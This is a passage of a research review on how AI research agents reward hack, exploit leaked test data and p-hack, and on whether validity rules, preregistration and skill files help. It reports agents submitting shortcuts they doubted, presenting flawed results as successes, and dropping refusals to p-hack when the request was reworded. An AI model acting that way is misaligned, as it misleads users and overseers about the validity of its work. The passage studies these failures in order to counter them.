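More than half of the average effect comes from GPT-5.4. The other six agents improved by 3.2 points on average, and among them only Sonnet 4.6 had a statistically significant change, which was a reduction. Opus 4.6's interval just excludes zero, but its change is not counted as significant because a separate test gave p = 0.087. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the rule, but that rise could be chance. Kimi K2.5's rates are low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. Its rate in the others was 46.8%.

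Prasad and colleagues also paired runs by the same agent on the same dataset, one without the rule and one with it, and kept the 552 pairs with clear verdicts. In 337 pairs, the agent reward hacked in the run without the rule. In 55 of those 337 (16%), the run with the rule was clean. But in 27 other pairs, the agent reward hacked only in the run with the rule, so agents vary between runs regardless of the rule, and some of the 55 would probably have been clean without it.

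The rule had more effect on what agents wrote. In the pairs where both runs were reward hacking, agents presented the shortcut as a success in 55.5% of runs without the rule and 36.6% with it. The share in which they called the method invalid or questionable rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Agents that did so under the rule followed its instruction to report a problem but ignored its instruction not to submit the shortcut. Many agents in AutoResearchEval similarly criticised their own findings and left them unchanged, but their prompt had no step for revising the report, whereas this one did.

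### Judging each experiment as it is logged

Prasad and colleagues added a reflection step to the rule for four of the agents. The agent had to mark each experiment valid, invalid or unsure and explain why in one line. It was not allowed to keep an experiment it had marked invalid, but, as with a checklist, the software did not check its verdicts.

Adding the step did not help. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate was 55.6% without the step (35 of 63) and 56.3% with it (40 of 71). Both groups had the validity rule. The samples are small, and the data are compatible with the step making the rate better or worse by roughly 16 points.

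Including runs without logged experiments, the rate rose from 49.3% to 56.3%. Kimi K2.5 accounts for the whole increase, going from five of 17 runs to 12 of 17. Many of its earlier runs had no logged experiments, but all 17 runs with the reflection step had them. The extra step may have made Kimi do more work, which gave it more chances to find the shortcut. Empty or truncated responses from the model's provider may also have cut the earlier runs short.

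### What agents wrote about the shortcut

Both judges found reward hacking in 681 runs, and Gemini 3 Flash then read what the agents had written in those runs. In 59.3% of them, the agent either named the specific shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy (42.7%) or questioned whether the strategy was valid (16.6%). Another 33.0% contained only general remarks about overfitting or generalisation. Prasad and colleagues also report 92.4% for "any awareness", but that figure includes the general remarks, which an agent might make about almost any model.

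The agents differed widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned it in 1.1%. Sonnet 4.6 presented it as a success in 43.2% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned it in 34.7%.

An agent that writes "averaging by entity lowers the error" may think it has found a useful feature, as a human analyst might, so naming a shortcut is not an admission of misconduct. The 16.6% are more troubling because those agents doubted the method and submitted it anyway.

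### Misconduct, design error or a bad objective

It is sometimes right for a model to rely on what it learned about a specific entity in training. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, trained a standard classifier to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the smartphone sensors of 30 people. When they split the recordings at random, so that the same people appeared in both the training and test data, the error rate was about 2%. When they tested on people the classifier had not seen, the error rate ranged from 27% with very little training data to 7% with the most. Only the second kind of test is informative about a tool for diagnosing new patients. But a tool meant to follow one patient over time should learn that patient's habits, and the right test for it uses later recordings of the same patient.

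Varoquaux, who reviewed that study, likewise argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) that whether such an effect is a confound depends on the scientific or clinical question.

Without the validity rule, nothing in the BAITBENCH prompt indicated that the model would have to work on new entities. The agent's goal was to get the lowest error on a test set full of known entities, and a lookup is a good way to do that. A careful researcher would still have mentioned that the lookup only works for known entities, but it is a stretch to call the choice cheating. The rule lists entity overlap as a reason to reject an improvement, so an agent that is given the rule and deliberately uses a lookup is breaking an instruction. The 54.0% with the rule is therefore better evidence of misconduct than the 60.2% without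 it, even though it is lower.

The judges' definition of reward hacking still includes accidents, because it covers "ordinary optimization" that produces a good public score and a poor hidden one, even when the submitted code is clean. On the smallest datasets, this could happen to an agent that did nothing unusual. With 100 rows, the training data of the first two tasks contain only 20 distinct entities or groups of duplicates. A linear regression, one of the first methods most analysts would try, has 50 weights to adjust when there are 50 columns. That is enough to fit 20 targets almost exactly, including the parts that nobody could predict from the columns. The regression then does well on the public test rows, which are near-copies of the training rows, and fails on the hidden set.

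This may help explain why reward hacking was most common on the smallest datasets. The rate was 70.7% at 100 rows, 52.7% at 10,000 and 47.9% at 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest instead that more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn. Both explanations are compatible with the one exception they found, the entity task, where the rate did not fall as the dataset grew. The names in that task make a lookup easy at any dataset size.

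The judges' evidence also suggests a mixture. In 409 of the 681 runs that both judges flagged, at least one judge saw the exploit in the submitted code. In the other 272 (40%), neither did, and these include all 41 flagged runs on the coin-flip task. In the coin-flip verdicts of reward hacking, the median gap between public and hidden accuracy was 25 points, about what an agent would get by keeping the best of 50 random guessers on 20 test rows. Copying the test labels would have produced a gap near 50. Most of these cases therefore look like post-hoc selection, a design error that the prompt encouraged by having the agent work in a loop and keep whatever raised the public score.

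The definition is also too lenient in one respect. On the coin-flip task, agents often read the test labels to score candidate models or search for good combinations, although the prompt expressly prohibited this. The judges did not count it as reward hacking if the leak was not built into the submission itself and the submission scored near chance on the hidden set. A count of broken rules would therefore have given a quite different rate. The judges' criterion helps explain why the reward hacking rate was only 16.3% on that task, compared with 82.5% for shared entities and 72.5% for near-duplicates.

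Prasad and colleagues ran several checks, mostly on the reliability of the verdicts. GLM-5.2, which is from a different model family than the agents, rejudged all the runs and flagged 59.5%, close to the original judges' average of 57.1%. Neither original judge was significantly more lenient towards its own family. Moving GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 to the same scaffold made no significant difference. On the first two tasks, the median error in flagged runs was about 1.0 higher on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with 0.01 in unflagged runs.

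These checks make it fairly certain that the flagged results do not hold up on new data. They don't show whether the agents did anything wrong, because all three judges used the same definition and could see the hidden scores. Human reviewers labelled 31 runs, mostly difficult ones, and each of the two original judges agreed with them in 19 of the 25 cases with clear verdicts. To tell whether agents were disobeying or were following a bad objective, researchers would have to change the objective, for example by telling agents that their final score will come from new entities.

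The measured effect of the rule is more reliable than the rate in either condition, because the judges used the same definition in both. Cases where an agent used a leak by accident may have made the effect look smaller, since a rule against exploiting leaks can't help an agent that hasn't noticed one. But GPT-5.4 improved greatly on the same tasks, and the other agents had the same warning.

### Rules that forbid a specific act

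A more specific rule had a much larger effect in an experiment from April. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave agents machine-learning projects with the answers to a public test set in the working folder. A simulated user kept demanding a better public score for up to 30 rounds. Overall, agents exploited the answers in 403 of 1,326 runs.

Chen and colleagues compared three prompts by running four agents (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) once on each of three tasks under each prompt. All 12 runs exploited the answers under the normal prompt. Nine did when the prompt included a reminder to treat the answers as a held-out test set, and only one did when it explicitly banned using them for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction. Chance cannot explain the drop from 12 to one, but with so few runs the true rate under the ban could still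 be as high as 38%.

The literal wording of the warning mattered. On a task about locating Japanese characters in images, Opus 4.6 reread the milder reminder and decided not to train on the answers, but then copied them into its submission. On another task, Sonnet 4.6, which was working under the ban, proposed using the answers, then reread the instruction and dropped the idea.

Three of the four agents were also tested in BAITBENCH, where the validity rule reduced their average rate only from 71.7% to 58.7%. One likely reason is that an agent can recognise a banned act, such as loading the column of answers, when it writes the code, whereas the validity rule requires it to work out whether an improvement is genuine and doesn't explain how. BAITBENCH's prompt also banned using the test answers, but the shortcuts in its first two tasks need only the training data, so an agent could obey the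 ban and still exploit the leak. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the pressure from the user, so the wording of the rules may not account for the whole difference.

A third comparison falls in between. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play Wordle and two other puzzles with access to a hidden solution file and an exploitable bug. All five cheated less when the prompt included an instruction to follow the rules, and less still when it explicitly forbade hacking, but some cheating remained. Software recorded each use of a planted hack, so these results don't depend on a model's judgement, although merely opening the solution file counted as cheating.

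The validity rule could prescribe a specific check. Little, another reviewer of the smartphone study, suggests in his part of the Little and colleagues article that researchers split the data both by record and by person, and look for a confound if the results differ. A BAITBENCH agent could do this by setting aside all the training rows of some entities and measuring its error on those rows. In the worked example, the lookup would have an error of 0.56 on familiar entities and at least 2.06 on those set aside. The near-duplicates have no names to split by, so the agent would first have to group similar rows.

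## Prompts for and against p-hacking in statistical analysis

An agent can p-hack, reporting the best of many reasonable analyses, without touching a test set or exploiting a leak. Statistical data analysis is a good place to study this. To find out whether a job programme raised employment, an analyst must decide whom to include, which outcome to use, what to adjust for and how to calculate the uncertainty. Many combinations of these choices, called specifications, are defensible, and they can give different answers. If the data come from a published study, researchers can compare the agent's result with the published estimate, which is roughly what a careful analysis would find but may be wrong. If the data are simulated, they can compare it with the true answer.

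Most of these experiments use social-science data, so they apply to machine-learning research only by analogy. The analogy is closest when a machine-learning agent picks a metric, dataset or baseline after seeing some results. It is weaker when the agent can collect more data or run more seeds, which a social scientist with one survey can't do.

### Refusals and rewordings

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested the two coding agents on data from four published papers with null or near-null results. The researchers used eight prompts and ran each combination of agent, paper and prompt ten times, for 640 sessions. Under ordinary prompts, the agents' estimates stayed close to the published ones. When the researchers bluntly asked for a significant result, the agents tended to refuse and call the request misconduct.

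Both agents stopped refusing when the researchers instead asked for the upper bound of the plausible estimates and presented this as responsible reporting of uncertainty. The agents searched through many specifications and reported the most favourable, in some cases tripling the estimated effect. Finding the largest defensible estimate is legitimate if the report labels it as that. It becomes p-hacking when someone presents the upper bound as the estimate, which the agent cannot control. Still, the agents seem to have recognised p-hacking mainly when the request described it that way, much as the agents in the leak experiments obeyed a ban on a named act better than a general warning.

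*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) varied the model and the persona in about 5,000 runs. Four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree by measuring different things. The five personas ranged from an analyst who had heard that the hypothesis was implausible to one explicitly encouraged to p-hack.

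The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those two extremes, depending on the dataset. Telling the agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Most of the shift came from instructions to look for support. The results also depended on the model, especially on two of the datasets.

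An AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected those with serious faults, such as made-up results. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs under the three personas that did not seek confirmation, and 53% to 57% under the two that did. Removing these runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it, because many of the steered analyses were defensible on their own. An auditor that judges one analysis at a time can't reject a reasonable specification just because the agent chose it for its result.

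More capable models are not necessarily harder to steer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested fourteen models on simulated hospital-merger data with a known true effect. The models most likely to reach the correct conclusion under neutral wording were often the most likely to abandon it when the prompt hinted at a desired result. Part of this may be arithmetic, since a model that rarely reaches the correct conclusion has few chances to abandon it.

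Some of these effects have already faded. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, November 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which agents played researchers with views on immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona reported a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona reported a significant positive effect. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona's views.

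### Similar estimates, opposite verdicts

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, June 2026) tested Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) on the same immigration question that 73 human teams had earlier answered with identical data. Each agent completed 20 independent runs per prompt. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, analysed the data and stated whether the data supported the hypothesis that more immigration reduces support for social policy.

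Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex fitted 18, while a sample of 20 human teams averaged 16. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The agents' estimates were close to the human ones on most outcomes, but the agents could search the web and may have found the earlier studies.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more diverse. For Codex, this is true of the number of statistical models but not of how much they differed. On a scale where 1 means that two statistical models share every recorded choice, the typical pair from Codex scored 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for pairs from the human teams and pairs from Claude Code. *AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) likewise found that AI models concentrated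 on a narrow set of options when they repeated an exercise that 164 human teams had done.

Two further prompts were meant to influence the agents. One described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The other, the confirmatory prompt, told it to try defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported.

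| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Confirmatory | 18 | 5 |

Claude Code's verdicts flipped under the confirmatory prompt, but its estimates changed little. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

That contrast is less surprising given that the prompt told the agent to select among results, while the 26.0% describes all the models it fitted, not just the ones it emphasised. An analyst who runs the same fifty regressions as everyone else but highlights the three that agree with the client leaves the distribution of results unchanged.

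Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the flip mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code stated in advance what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans, for example a significantly negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. Under the confirmatory prompt, it did so in eight of 20. In the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule, it reported support for the hypothesis at least ten times.

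But there were 18 supporting verdicts in total, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have declared support, compared with none of the 11 runs with a rule under the neutral prompt. Leaving out the rule therefore can't be the main cause. Agents that wrote a rule did so after reading the confirmatory instruction, and the number of plans with the strict kind, which counts significant outcomes, fell from six to two. Some agents also departed from their plans. One chose a lenient count of estimates over the non-significant test that its plan had named as primary. Someone other than the agent probably needs to provide the decision rule, with software applying it to the results.

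### False findings without a request to cheat

The confirmatory prompt openly asked for a biased selection, but Gunsilius and colleagues made a milder request. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked the agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and told it to explain why it chose that finding and to discuss the finding's exploratory nature.

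Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of these datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%, where a sound test would give 5%. If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time, so an agent could reach the lower of the agents' rates without an elaborate search.

The error came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to test it, not from the code. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's finished programs on new datasets without an effect, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, about the rate expected by chance.

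The agents often knew that searching had weakened their evidence. Opus, Sonnet and Sol adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests, with medians of 312 to 378 tests by their own count. But they never submitted the adjusted p-value as the result, and they gave it in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent. Similarly, in some AutoResearchEval runs, agents identified a serious flaw during a review but left the headline unchanged.

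Moving the adjusted p-value into the headline would help readers but would not make it reliable. An agent adjusts for the number of tests it happened to run, and that number depends on the data. In 200 runs on a real dataset with the treatment shuffled to remove any effect, Sol counted between 12 and 1,252 tests. The adjustment can also be far too severe. When Sol reanalyzed a well-known minimum wage study, it counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, although many of the 26 were minor variations on one another.

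In the same reanalysis, Sonnet 5.5 tried many analyses but refused to lead with the most significant result. It wrote that choosing the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks" would overstate the evidence. Its behavior matched the refusal, since its choice of analysis did not depend measurably on significance. But the same model reported false findings on 74% of the simulated datasets, so good conduct on one task is weak evidence of good conduct on another.

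### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that does not rely on the agent's own account. They rerun the agent many times on random parts of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. If it does so more often when that analysis happens to look significant, the original p-value is too low. The corrected value is

corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b),

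where a is the share of reruns that choose the analysis again when its p-value on the new sample is at most the original p, and b is the share when its p-value is higher. If a and b are equal, the choice did not depend on the result and p stays the same.

For example, GPT-6-Luna tested six welfare attitudes in the immigration data and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.0123). In its log, it had described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". In the reruns, it chose that analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable samples (a = 0.158) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (b = 0.064). The corrected p-value is about 0.03, so the result is weaker than the agent reported but still significant.

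On the simulated trials without an effect, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98.0% to 5.1%. But the correction requires hundreds of reruns for each p-value and misses many real effects. When the researchers added a true rise in employment of 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time. A single test of employment, chosen before anyone saw the data, detected the rise 78.8% of the time. This strongly favors choosing the analysis in advance, provided the researcher knows which outcome to test.

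### Preregistration when the data already exist

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the data and the exact analysis before seeing the results, usually with a timestamp in a public registry. It works because nobody can know yet which plan would succeed. Preregistration loses this protection if the agent already has the data. The agent can run fifty analyses in an afternoon, register the best one and then pretend to carry out the plan, and the timestamp won't reveal the earlier attempts.

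The plans in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness, because each agent had the data in its working folder when it wrote its plan. The plans did not restrict the work much either. Claude Code fitted 2.6 times as many models as its plans implied.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, address a related case, in which researchers use a language model to take measurements, for example by labelling thousands of texts. A researcher could reword the prompt until the labels show the desired effect. Ordinary preregistration cannot prevent this, because the researcher can test prompts on the model before registering. They suggest that the researcher finalize the procedure using current models, register it with a list of eligible model families, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards,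 since the prompt cannot have been tuned to a model that did not yet exist.

They tested this on two tasks with a known answer. In one, models had to identify AI-written reviews among reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. In the other, models judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories, and the later day should have been chosen about half the time. Of the prompts and settings that produced a false effect on one model, 73.9% in the first task and 72.7% in the second did not produce one on the next model. In a preregistered trial on a new model, Grok 4.20, six of seven did not produce a false effect. With only seven cases, the true rate could be as low as 42%.

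The threshold for a false effect was low. In the meal task, a configuration counted as hacked if it chose the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, which random guessing would do about 30% of the time. Some of the apparent protection therefore comes from chance results failing to repeat. Screening out chance results is useful in practice, but it does not show that the protocol would stop a prompt with a strong built-in bias.

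The protocol also does little against p-hacking when the agent is the analyst and the dataset is fixed. A regression that an agent selected for its low p-value will give the same p-value when a newer model runs it on the same data. If the plan lets the newer model choose the regression, it can search for a low p-value itself. Research agents would need new data, or a test set that stays locked until they have registered the plan.

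Shin, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) followed a strict procedure in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, which studied why a small game-playing program does worse when the game does not wait for it. They used AI agents in the research, with checks to keep unexamined agent output out of the results. They froze a plan for every experiment before opening its random seeds, and stored a SHA-256 hash of the plan, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. They also tested every analysis script on positive and negative controls before running it on the real results.

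Each plan set numerical thresholds for the verdict. Retraining the program would count as a "strong success" only if, among other conditions, the remaining loss from poor decisions was at most two percentage points. The retrained program beat the original, but the loss stayed above two points, so the researchers reported a partial success. Thresholds like these leave much less room for the kind of reinterpretation that flipped Claude Code's verdicts.

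However, the hash can only show that the text stayed the same after hashing. It can't show that nobody had run the experiment first, and in a simulator anyone can generate practice games. A frozen plan can also be flawed. In this study, 200 random seeds produced only 103 different games because 98 of the seeds led to the same one. Shin and colleagues noticed this and counted each distinct game once, but hashing would not have corrected a plan that treated the seeds as independent.

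Shin and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without frozen plans, so their study can't show how many errors the plans prevented. Gunsilius and colleagues came close to a design that could. They took data from three published experiments, removed any real effect by shuffling the treatment or inventing a fake one, and had GPT-6-Luna analyse 102 such datasets. It reported a significant finding in 97.1% of them. All three original studies had preregistered plans, but the researchers withheld these from the agent because a plan would obstruct the behaviour they wanted to study. It probably would, but they did not test this. Giving the agent the plans in half of the runs would have measured how much a plan written by someone else reduces false findings.

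## Skill files and checklists

Unlike a preregistered plan, which covers one study, a skill file covers a whole class of tasks, so an expert can write it once and any agent can reuse it.

### What a skill file contains and how an agent loads it

A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name and a short description, then the instructions. The folder may also hold reference documents, templates and scripts. When a session starts, the scaffold shows the model only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. The model reads a skill's instructions only if it decides from the description that the skill applies to its task. It opens the reference documents later, if the instructions point to them.

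This arrangement saves space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills from K-Dense, the company behind K-Bench. A typical description takes up 67 tokens (word fragments), and a typical instruction file 2,857. The 163 descriptions together fill 7.1% of a 200,000-token window, while the library's full documentation is many times larger than the window. However, the agent has to choose a skill based on a description of about fifty words, and some descriptions are hard to tell apart, including those of two study-design skills.

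### A checklist for designing experiments

For example, the *Experiment Design Checklist* on skills.sh, a website that collects skill files, gives the agent eight steps to follow before any experiment runs.

The agent first writes a falsifiable prediction, with the expected effect size and the reason for it, and describes what a null result would look like. It then lists what it will vary, measure and hold constant, with a reason for each choice. An agent that did this properly would avoid many of the errors in EXP-Bench, and it would have to explain why it fixed its hyperparameters.

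For baselines, the checklist suggests random guessing, the simplest reasonable method, a standard published method and the new method without its key parts. It requires the best published method only if the agent claims to beat it. The agent records each baseline's source and hyperparameters, and whether it reran the baseline or copied the published score. It then plans ablations that change one thing at a time and predicts the result of each.

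The fifth step covers confounds, or other possible explanations for the result. The agent should give every method the same tuning budget, look for overlap between training and test data, and check that its baselines reproduce their known scores. In the statistics step, it should run at least three random seeds per method, preferably five, report a measure of spread, and correct for multiple comparisons. Finally, the agent estimates how much compute the experiment needs, and it may also write down its main metric, analysis and criterion for success in advance.

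These items cover most, but not all, of the design errors research agents make. The checklist requires keeping training and test data strictly separate, but it doesn't require the agent to use validation data to choose between versions. An agent could follow every step and still pick the version with the best test score. The process also ends with a design document, and no later step compares the finished paper with it.

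The checklist's minimum of three seeds per method conflicts with the test it recommends for comparing two methods when the distribution of scores is unknown. That test, the Mann–Whitney test, uses only the ranking of the scores. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run of the new method beats every run of the baseline, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. An agent that used three seeds per method and this test could therefore never find a significant difference at the 5% level. With five runs per method, the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The checklist also asks for a power analysis, which should reveal the problem if the agent does one.

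### SkillsBench

The main evidence on whether skills help comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2026), which tested seven combinations of model and scaffold on 84 tasks in 11 fields, for a total of 7,308 runs. Automatic tests determined whether each run passed. The agents worked under three conditions: without skills, with skills written by people, and with instructions the agent had to write for itself before starting.

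Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. All seven combinations improved by at least 13.6 points. But the gain was only 4.5 points in software engineering and 6.0 in mathematics, compared with 51.9 in healthcare. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help less in fields where the models' training already covered the common procedures.

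Skills that the models wrote for themselves did not help. The pass rate fell by an average of 1.3 points across the five combinations that tested them. Agents often wrote vague advice, such as recommending a popular data library, without the specific steps that the task needed. On some specialised tasks, they did not identify any gaps in their knowledge.

Newer models also gain from human-written skills. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reports an average gain of 16.6 points on a later version of the benchmark, which has 87 tasks and 18 combinations. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gained between 18 and 25 points in their own companies' scaffolds.

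In the February version, 16 of the 84 tasks had lower pass rates with skills. The largest drop, 39.3 points, is probably too big to be chance, but many of the smaller ones may be luck. Zhang and Long analysed 7,554 later runs and found net losses on 17 of 83 tasks, none of them statistically significant, and significant gains on 26. One clustering task gained 38.1 points in an early batch of runs and lost 28.2 in a later batch with different agents, although its skill files had not changed. Each agent had at most three runs per condition, so the analysis could easily miss real harm, but it does show that a count of tasks with lower scores is poor evidence of harm.

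### Short skills and long documentation

Li and colleagues found that tasks with two or three skills gained 18.6 points, and tasks with four or more gained 5.9. When they grouped the skills by how elaborate they were, detailed skills raised scores by 18.8 points and compact ones by 17.1, but comprehensive documentation lowered them by 2.9.

Long documentation may make it harder for an agent to find the relevant instruction, and may use up context that the agent needs for its work. It is also more likely to include a general rule that conflicts with the task.

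These explanations are plausible, but the comparison is weak because nobody gave the agents both a short and a long skill for the same task. The result for comprehensive skills comes from 140 runs on about four tasks. Without skills, agents already passed those tasks 42.8% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the tasks that had detailed skills, so they had less room to improve. The advice to keep skills short is sensible, but SkillsBench does not establish that shorter skills work better.

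### What the gains measure

evaluatingevals' *SkillsBench Review* praises the comparison with and without skills but objects to how the tasks were chosen. Healthcare, which showed the largest gain, has only two tasks, and manufacturing has three. The benchmark also accepts only tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which excludes most work that depends on judgement, as experimental design largely does.

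The review's most serious criticism is that the same people wrote the tasks and the skills. In one task, the agent must compare hedge funds' holdings in two quarters of 2025, and the skill includes a script for comparing those same quarters. The skill does not contain the answer, but few users will have a skill that fits their task so closely. evaluatingevals therefore considers the 16.2 points a possible upper bound.

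Zhang and Long later found three tasks in which the skill also supplied information needed to pass the grader. One task requires calculating the distance between an earthquake and the edge of a tectonic plate, and the grader accepts an error of only 0.01 km. The answer depends on which map projection the agent uses. The skill specifies the right one, but the task never mentions projections. Zhang and Long tried two other ways of calculating the distance, and both failed even though they identified the correct earthquake.

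The three tasks gained 74.6 points on average. Without them, the overall gain in Zhang and Long's data falls only from 18.7 to 16.1 points. But their search was not exhaustive, and some of the other large gains may have a similar cause.

Zhang and Long also found a selection error that researchers could make when trying to improve on these results. Suppose a system loads a skill only for tasks on which the agent did badly without one. In the recorded runs, this policy seems to add 2 to 3 points, but it uses the same score, which is partly luck, both to decide whether to load the skill and to calculate the gain. When they shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, the policy still appeared to add 4 to 7 points. On runs that were not used to make the decision, the policy produced no significant improvement.

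### Skills written by a model for data science

SkillsBench tested instructions that an agent wrote just before a task. A team might instead have a model write one reusable skill for each common type of work. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested this in July with four skills that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and no human edited. The skills covered data cleaning, database queries, statistical analysis and structured reports.

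Each skill had a line on when to use it, a core procedure, worked examples and reference notes. Huang removed the examples, the notes or both to see whether any part helped. Nine model configurations attempted 56 tasks three times in each of five conditions, for 7,560 runs. One further condition tested a rule that the task takes priority over the skill, and another tested an irrelevant skill of the same length about setting up office supplies.

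| Text added to the task | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Core procedure | 67.5% |
| Core procedure and examples | 68.5% |
| Core procedure and reference notes | 67.3% |
| Full skill | 67.5% |
| Full skill and priority rule | 68.7% |
| Irrelevant skill of equal length | 66.9% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The full skill did about as well as the instructions on office supplies but made the input 4.5 times as long. Its effect compared with no skill was −0.8 points, with a 95% interval of −3.8 to 2.0, so a large average benefit on these tasks is unlikely.

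In data cleaning, general advice sometimes overrode the task. One task required filling missing ages with the median, but the skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value when less than 30% of a column is missing. When the notes were included, the output followed them and failed. Similarly, an instruction to use modern machine-learning practice led Claude Code to rewrite the Dreamer baseline.

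The experiment had little room to detect a benefit because models without a skill almost always passed or almost always failed 39 of the 56 tasks. The models also had to answer in one attempt, without running code, and most date from 2024 or 2025. Huang did not include a skill written by an expert, so it is unclear whether these tasks would have shown the benefit of a good one. Huang also deliberately left out experiment design because automatic tests cannot capture the judgement it requires.

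### When the agent must find the skill

In SkillsBench, the right skills were already in the agent's working environment. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made the same tasks more realistic in stages, using a collection of 34,198 public skills. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
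| The task's own skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2% |
| The same, mixed with other skills | 43.5% |
| The agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% |
| The agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Most of the benefit disappeared. In the last search condition, two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse than without skills. Liu and colleagues think irrelevant skills misled them. However, with three runs per task, drops of 2.0 and 0.8 points could easily be due to chance.

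Part of the problem was that the agent often did not load all the skills. Claude loaded all of a task's own skills in 49% of runs when they were the only ones available, and in 31% when others were mixed in. But loading them was not always enough. Kimi loaded skills more often than Claude, but explicitly telling it to load them all did not improve its score.

Telling an agent to load a design checklist would be safer than relying on it to find one, because an agent asked to "beat this baseline" may not recognise that the task involves experimental design. The agent could also adapt the checklist to the task before using it. Opus 4.6's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it used skills it had found and adapted.

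### Passed tasks and avoided errors

All these experiments count passed tasks, which is not the same as measuring whether an agent designs sound experiments. The SkillsBench graders compare each run's answer with a known correct one and mark the run wrong if they differ. A researcher testing a new method has no known answer to check against, and a skill that prevented leakage could even lower the method's score.

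The earthquake skill may have worked because it gave the agent information it needed and probably would not have guessed. Research agents, however, often already know the relevant rule. In AutoResearchEval, they identified broken baselines in their own work but left their conclusions unchanged. Repeating a rule in a skill file will not help much if the agent knows it but fails to act on it.

The experimental-design skill in Kassis and colleagues' library includes the rule that 100 cells from each of three mice count as three replicates, not 300. But their paper does not evaluate whether the skills improve scientific work. K-Dense has published benchmarks of several skills, but Kassis and colleagues say that "those studies do not validate the collection". They recommend a controlled trial in which only the installed skills vary. The answer key should come from published conventions, not from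 the skill's text, to avoid the problem with the earthquake task.

No published trial appears to have compared how often leakage, weak baselines or reporting errors occur in agents' own experiments with and without a checklist. The nearest result is from BAITBENCH, where a validity rule reduced reward hacking by 6.2 percentage points, but that rule was a short warning about leaks rather than a checklist.

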